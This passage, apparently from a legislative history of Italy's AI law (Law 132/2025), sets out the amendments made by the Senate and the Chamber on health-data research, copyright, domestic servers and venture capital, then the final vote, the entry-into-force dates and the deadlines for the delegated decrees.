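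The police exemption was added late. On 11 March the rapporteurs opposed one amendment to Article 6 (6.4) and set another (6.7) aside. New versions of both reached the budget committee on 19 March, and these are probably the source of the exemption and of the clause on domestic servers. The committees also told the government to write separate rules for AI in police work, under its delegated power to adapt Italian law to the AI Act.

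### Health data for research, and the Garante's part

Article 8's declaration of public interest gives health researchers a basis in the GDPR for processing sensitive data. The declaration originally covered only public and non-profit bodies. The Senate added Italy's research hospitals (IRCCS) and private health-sector operators working on projects that involve a public body, a non-profit body or an IRCCS.

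The text sets no minimum for that partner's contribution, so a company could supply most of the money and technology and still qualify, though the ethics committee and the Garante would have to examine the project. On the floor, the Senate rejected an amendment from the Greens and Left Alliance to exclude private bodies altogether and one from Italia Viva to remove the non-profit condition.

Much of the new Article 8 comes from amendment 8.13, by four Lega senators. It extended the permitted research to human physiology, biomechanics and biology, even outside health care. It also let researchers process personal data to anonymise or pseudonymise it, or to produce synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), as long as they informed the people concerned. The version published on 11 March did not mention private partners. They were probably added in a third version, which reached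 the budget committee a week later.

The Senate added the last extension in plenary by approving Amendment 8.301, from Senator Sigismondi of Brothers of Italy. It allows the same processing for research on athletes' movements and performance, subject to the commercial rights of event organisers. It was the only amendment to Articles 6 to 22 that the Senate approved at that stage. The wording is in C. 2316, the text sent to the Camera dei deputati.

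The Garante gave its opinion on the bill in August 2024. Print 1146-A doesn't show which of the Garante's requests the Senate followed, because it reproduces only the opinions of Senate committees and attributes no change to the Garante. It does show that the Garante gained two advisory tasks. AGENAS must obtain its opinion before issuing guidelines on anonymisation and synthetic data, and the health minister must consult it on the decree under the new Article 9.

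### Venture capital and copyright

Article 21 of the government's bill reserved the one-billion-euro investment programme for companies with both their registered office and their operations in Italy. The Senate dropped the registered-office requirement. A company registered in another country can now receive money if it operates in Italy, even under the part of the programme meant to create "national technology champions". The change makes more companies eligible but weakens the guarantee that the champions will be Italian.

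The committees also allowed "quasi-equity", financing that falls between a loan and a shareholding. Quantum computing and telecommunications, previously sectors in their own right, now qualify as technologies that support AI or cybersecurity. Basso had proposed putting the whole sum into AI, given how much other countries were spending, but the rapporteurs opposed this.

The copyright article, now Article 25 of the law, has two parts. The first, which the Senate did not change, protects works of the "human" intellect, including those made with AI tools, if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

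The Senate rewrote the second part, on copying works to train or run AI. The government's version allowed AI models to reproduce and extract works in line with Articles 70-ter and 70-quater of the copyright law, the existing exceptions for text and data mining. The new version allows this only for text and data mining, and only with material online or in databases to which the user has lawful access. It also keeps the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, applicable. It came from amendments 24.6 and 24.9, which Forza Italia and Lega senators reworded at the rapporteurs' request.

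The changes clarify rights holders' legal position more than they increase their control over their work. The rapporteurs opposed a Five Star Movement amendment that would have made AI providers identify and trace the sources their systems were trained on, as well as the party's proposals on payment for creators. Without a duty to disclose sources, authors may struggle to prove that a company copied their work unlawfully, even though the bill makes such copying a crime.

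### What the Senate voted down

The longest dispute in the surviving debate on Article 6 was about satellites. Basso's amendment 6.301 would have kept the duty to use servers in Italy only for strategic data, and required any satellite transmission to use nationally controlled infrastructure and Italian or European satellites. The full wording is in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale (1146-A) Emendamenti* (2025).

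Opposition senators said that the majority had supported the idea until the government intervened. Senator Marton of the Five Star Movement suspected the reason was Starshield, the military counterpart of Elon Musk's Starlink network, but offered no proof. Lucio Malan, who leads the Brothers of Italy senators, replied that the committees' text was stricter because it covered all AI systems for public use. He was right about servers but did not address transmission. Basso later argued that the result would be expensive storage for harmless data and no protection for sensitive data in transit.

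Amendment 7.5, from the Democratic Party, would have added informed consent to the patient's right to know about AI. Senator Camusso said that the rapporteurs had answered such requests by pointing to existing law, and asked how AI could change everything yet require no new safeguards. The existing law on consent to treatment still applies, but it does not clearly give patients a separate choice about the tools a doctor uses. The amendment would not have fully settled this, because it did not say what should happen if a patient accepted the treatment but refused the AI.

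The Senate also rejected every amendment to the two articles on employment and passed both with the government's wording essentially intact. Several amendments would have given trade unions a say in how companies introduce AI or a place in the ministry's observatory. Amendment 10.29 would have let collective agreements create a workers' representative for AI risks. In amendment 10.20, Camusso sought to address discrimination by automated systems in hiring and staff management and to add a human check.

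## The Chamber's amendments, the final vote and entry into force

After the Senate's first vote in March 2025, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber amended ten of the bill's 28 articles and passed it on 25 June. One change removed a requirement to keep public-sector AI on servers in Italy, which the Senate had just added. The Senate accepted all the changes on 17 September, and the law took effect on 10 October.

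### The ten changes

The Chamber's rapporteurs were Andrea Caroppo (Forza Italia) for the IX committee and Beatriz Colombo (Brothers of Italy) for the X committee. At the first sitting, on 16 April, both asked their colleagues to move quickly. Deputies filed 383 amendments. On 12 June the joint committees voted on most of them in just over two and a half hours, according to the minutes in the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025).

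The table combines those minutes with print 1146-B, which sets the text approved by the Camera dei deputati beside the Senate's.

| Article | The Chamber's change | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3(4) | AI must not harm the freedom of democratic debate through unlawful interference | Ghirra (Greens and Left Alliance), 3.15, reworded |
| 4(4) | Children under fourteen need parental consent for data processing as well as for access to AI | Boscaini (Forza Italia) and three opposition deputies, 4.11 to 4.14, reworded |
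| 5(1)(a) | Mentions robotics and support for small firms | Squeri (Forza Italia), 5.4; Casu (Democratic Party) and Del Barba (Italia Viva), 5.5 and 5.6 |
| 6(2) | Deletes the duty to use servers in Italy | Ascani (Democratic Party), 6.4; Pastorella (Azione), 6.5; the government, 6.15 |
| 8(5) | Deletes ethics-committee approval for health research | Pastorella, 8.10 |
| 12(3) | Rewords the cost clause for the observatory on AI at work | Full Chamber |
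| 16(1) | Bars new obligations on training data where the AI Act applies | Peluffo (Democratic Party), 16.3 |
| 19(6) to (8) | Creates a coordination committee of ministers | Full Chamber |
| 20(4) | Preserves AGCOM's powers as Digital Services Coordinator | Full Chamber |
| 28(1) | Limits ACN's partners by country | Ascani, 28.2, reworded |

All seven articles that changed in committee include at least one opposition amendment, although the majority rejected most other opposition amendments. The committees finished on 17 June without touching Articles 12, 19 and 20, so the changes to those articles date from the following week. The new cost clause in Article 12 probably came from the budget committee, which had put off giving its opinion until the bill reached the floor. The clause makes little practical difference because the observatory had to manage with existing resources under both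 versions.

Ghirra wanted to protect political debate from interference by other states and private companies. She refused the rapporteurs' first rewording because it weakened her proposal, then accepted a second one on 17 June. The final text covers interference by anyone, but it names neither states nor companies and requires no action against them.

The Senate's text of Article 4 required a parent's consent for a child under fourteen to use AI, but had no matching rule for the child's data, so the Chamber added one. The rapporteurs first proposed wording that did not mention the GDPR. Undersecretary Butti argued that the GDPR applied whether or not the law cited it, but the final version cites both the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. Approval of this version also ruled out a vote on a Five Star Movement proposal to set the age at which children could consent for themselves at sixteen.

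Article 28 had allowed ACN to join consortia, foundations and companies with Italian and foreign partners if the prime minister agreed. The Chamber limited this, as a general rule, to partners from Italy and other EU countries. ACN can also work with partners from NATO countries, or from non-European countries that have an AI cooperation agreement with Italy, but only where the national interest justifies it. Read literally, the text excludes Switzerland, which is European but belongs to neither the EU nor NATO. Ascani had preferred her original version but welcomed the priority for Italian and European technology.

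The new committee in Article 19 coordinates publicly funded or supervised bodies, including foundations, that work on digital innovation and AI. The committee decides which bodies those are. The prime minister or a delegated authority chairs it, and its members include the ministers for the economy, enterprise, universities, health and public administration. It is separate from the interministerial committee that approves the national AI strategy and from the Article 20 committee that coordinates AgID and ACN. Butti later said the aim was to rationalise the foundations' contribution, particularly their finances.

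The Chamber kept the bill's choice of supervisors. Ascani argued that governments may themselves use high-risk AI, so the supervisor should be beyond their influence. Salvatore Deidda, who chaired the IX committee, replied that independent authorities often have members with clear political backgrounds. Butti added that no EU country had set up a new independent authority for the purpose, though this did not answer the case for using an existing one, such as the Garante.

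### The duty to use servers in Italy

The government's bill did not require public-sector AI to run on Italian servers. The Senate's joint committees added this requirement in March 2025 as Article 6(2), to guarantee "the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data". The majority then refused on the Senate floor to limit it to strategic data.

Two opposition deputies, Ascani and Pastorella, proposed deleting the paragraph. By 27 May the government had filed an identical amendment. This meant the bill would almost certainly have to return to the Senate, so opposition deputies argued that accepting their other improvements would take no extra time. The committees approved the deletion on 12 June, and their minutes record no discussion of the reasons.

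Butti explained the deletion on 16 July, when the bill was back in the Senate's joint committees. He said that it made the text more straightforward and easier to interpret, and that all the groups in the Chamber had supported it (minutes in the Senato della Repubblica's *14ª Seduta* (2025)). The first point has some merit, since under Article 5 public bodies "may" prefer suppliers with data centres in Italy, while Article 6 would have forced them to use Italian servers for all data.

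The Democratic Party senators gave a more practical reason in a motion, writing that the duty would have forced every AI supplier to the public sector to move to Italian cloud services, at a cost that could have put many small firms in difficulty. EU law may also have played a part, though Butti did not mention it, since the Commission had already objected to the milder preference in Article 5.

Senators Basso, of the Democratic Party, and Nave, of the Five Star Movement, criticised the government's reversal. In March it had insisted on keeping all the data in Italy, and three months later it accepted a text that did not require this even for strategic data. However, in the Chamber Basso's own party had proposed deleting the requirement, and Article 5 still includes an optional preference for keeping strategic data in Italy.

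With amendments 6.1 to 6.3, Basso's group tried to restore the duty to keep public-sector AI in Italy, but only for strategic data. The budget committee invoked Article 81 of the Constitution against all three, which made them inadmissible. Basso found this hard to understand, because the Senate had already approved a broader duty. The committees' chair, Zaffini, replied that the committees could only take note of the budget committee's opinion. The law therefore contains no general duty of this kind, and commentaries from spring 2025 that describe one refer to the Senate's version.

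### Health research without ethics-committee approval

Pastorella's amendment removed the ethics-committee approval that Article 8 had required and left only the notification to the Garante, which still has thirty days to block a project. The rapporteurs and the government supported the change, and the committees approved it without recorded debate.

The main argument for the deletion is that it removes a step that could delay projects or duplicate other checks. Ethical review still applies where other laws require it, for example in clinical trials of medicines. The Garante keeps its powers to inspect, prohibit and penalise.

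The Garante examines whether the use of personal data is lawful and secure, while an ethics committee can also consider whether the research is worth doing and fair to patients. The difference matters because Article 8(2) allows researchers to reuse health data without new consent once they have removed direct identifiers, and a general notice on a website is enough to inform patients. The Chamber removed one of the two checks on such projects but kept the Senate's extension of Article 8 to private companies.

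### The limit on rules for training data

Article 16, which the Senate added, empowers the government to issue decrees regulating the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI. The decrees must identify the cases that need rules and set out the rights and obligations of anyone who wants to use such data, algorithms or methods. They must also provide for compensation, injunctions and penalties, and send disputes to the specialised business courts.

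The Chamber added that the decrees may not impose further obligations "in the areas subject to" the AI Act. This addition, which resembles the "no new obligations" clause in Article 3, protects developers from a second set of requirements and lowers the risk of another conflict with EU law.

The limit also makes it harder to help authors. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and an Italian decree requiring a complete list of protected works would probably exceed the limit. Yet the Democratic Party, whose deputy Peluffo had proposed the limit, asked the government in July to ensure "public and exhaustive" disclosure of such works. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless copyright falls outside the areas the AI Act covers. The new wording doesn't settle whether it does, so the government will have to decide how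 much it can require when it drafts the decree.

### The Senate's last reading

Article 104 of the Senate's rules allowed senators to consider only the Chamber's changes, and any new amendment would have sent the bill back to the Chamber for another vote. Ascani had complained in May of "de facto monocameralism", the habit of letting only one house make real changes. The Chamber had made some real changes to this bill, but the Senate had little chance to respond to them.

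The last reading was narrow in scope. The joint committees met on 16, 23 and 30 July to consider the bill, to which senators had filed 64 amendments. Zaffini ruled out 49 under Article 104 and another six because of the budget committee's opinion. The committees rejected the remaining nine on 30 July. The rapporteur Rosa and the government opposed all nine.

One of the amendments that Zaffini ruled out, the Democratic Party's 3.11, would have restored the visible "IA" mark from the government's original Article 23 in almost the same words. Amendment 19.1 reached a vote and failed, although it would only have specified which delegated authority could chair the new committee in Article 19. The law mentions two, one for security and one for digital innovation, but does not specify which can chair. Other rejected amendments would have given the ministers for labour, culture, education and defence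 seats on that committee.

On 17 September the opposition's case on the floor was that the law provided no money and did too little on training, work and authors' rights. Its deputies had argued these points in more detail before the Chamber's committees:

- **Money.** Emma Pavanelli of the Five Star Movement called the bill's 300 million euros wholly insufficient. Caroppo replied that this was a large sum for a national AI market worth 1.2 billion. The figure of 300 million does not match the text, in which the only new spending is the 300,000 euros a year for the foreign ministry's trials.
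- **Training.** Ascani wanted the delegation to include courses on AI for school staff. The committees rejected this, though the delegation does provide for training in general and for courses in universities and technical institutes.
- **Work.** Peluffo proposed giving trade unions and employers' organisations seats on the labour ministry's observatory. He recalled that the X committee had unanimously called for their involvement at the end of its own inquiry into AI. The committees rejected the proposal.
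- **Authors' rights.** Casu defended amendments that required prior consent for training on protected works and public registers of the works used. He argued that companies had exploited the exception for research to gather material for commercial use. The committees rejected these too.

The government mainly answered that the law was only a beginning. Butti told the Senate's committees in July that further measures would follow, including on work and welfare. He had earlier told deputies that Italy was already funding training and that comparisons with other countries' spending should take account of the years that spending covered. These replies deal with the criticism only if the later measures arrive with funding, and Article 24 forbids decrees issued under it to add to public spending.

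The Senate gave its final approval the same day, by a reported 77 votes to 55 with two abstentions.

### From approval to entry into force

Commentators sometimes confuse the four dates that followed one another in the autumn of 2025.

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | The Senate gives final approval | Ends the passage through Parliament |
| 23 September | The President of the Republic promulgates the law | Gives the law its official date |
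| 25 September | *Gazzetta Ufficiale* no. 223 publishes it | Starts the waiting period |
| 10 October | The law enters into force | Starts the deadlines for the decrees |

Under Article 73 of the Constitution, a law enters into force on the fifteenth day after publication unless it sets another date. Law 132/2025 sets no other date, so it entered into force on 10 October, fifteen days after its publication on 25 September.

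The law's number is 132. The number 1146 belongs to the Senate bill, so "Law 1146" is a mistake.

### The three delegations and their deadlines

The law gives the government three powers to issue legislative decrees. Each lasts twelve months from the law's entry into force, but the rules for extending that deadline differ.

| Article | Subject | Ordinary deadline | Deadline if extended |
|---|---|---|---|
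| 16 | Data, algorithms and methods for training AI | 10 October 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| 24(1) | Adapting Italian law to the AI Act | 10 October 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| 24(3) | Unlawful development and use of AI | 10 October 2026 | 9 December 2026 |

For Articles 16 and 24(3), the government must send its draft decrees to both houses, whose committees have sixty days to give an opinion. If they give none in that time, the government can adopt the decrees anyway. If the sixty days end less than thirty days before the delegation's deadline, or after it, the government gets sixty more days to adopt the decrees. A draft that reached Parliament between mid-July and 10 October 2026 would therefore have moved the deadline to 9 December.

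Article 24(1) follows the procedure for implementing EU law in Article 31 of Law 234/2012. That procedure gives the committees forty days and, under a similar condition, extends the deadline by three months. The government also needs opinions from the Garante and from the Unified Conference, which brings together the state, the regions and local authorities.

By early December 2026 the ordinary deadline had passed for all three delegations. The government could still use each delegation only if it had sent Parliament a draft decree in time, or if Parliament had granted a further extension by law. The first thing to check for any decree is therefore the date the government sent the draft to Parliament. Both houses publish that date with the draft, under government acts submitted for their opinion, and the *Gazzetta Ufficiale* publishes the adopted decrees.

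The law also sets deadlines for two ministerial decrees, which rank below legislative decrees and do not depend on the delegations. The labour minister had 90 days, until 8 January 2026, to set the observatory's membership and working rules. The health minister had 120 days, until 7 February 2026, to regulate the simplified use of personal data for research under Article 9.
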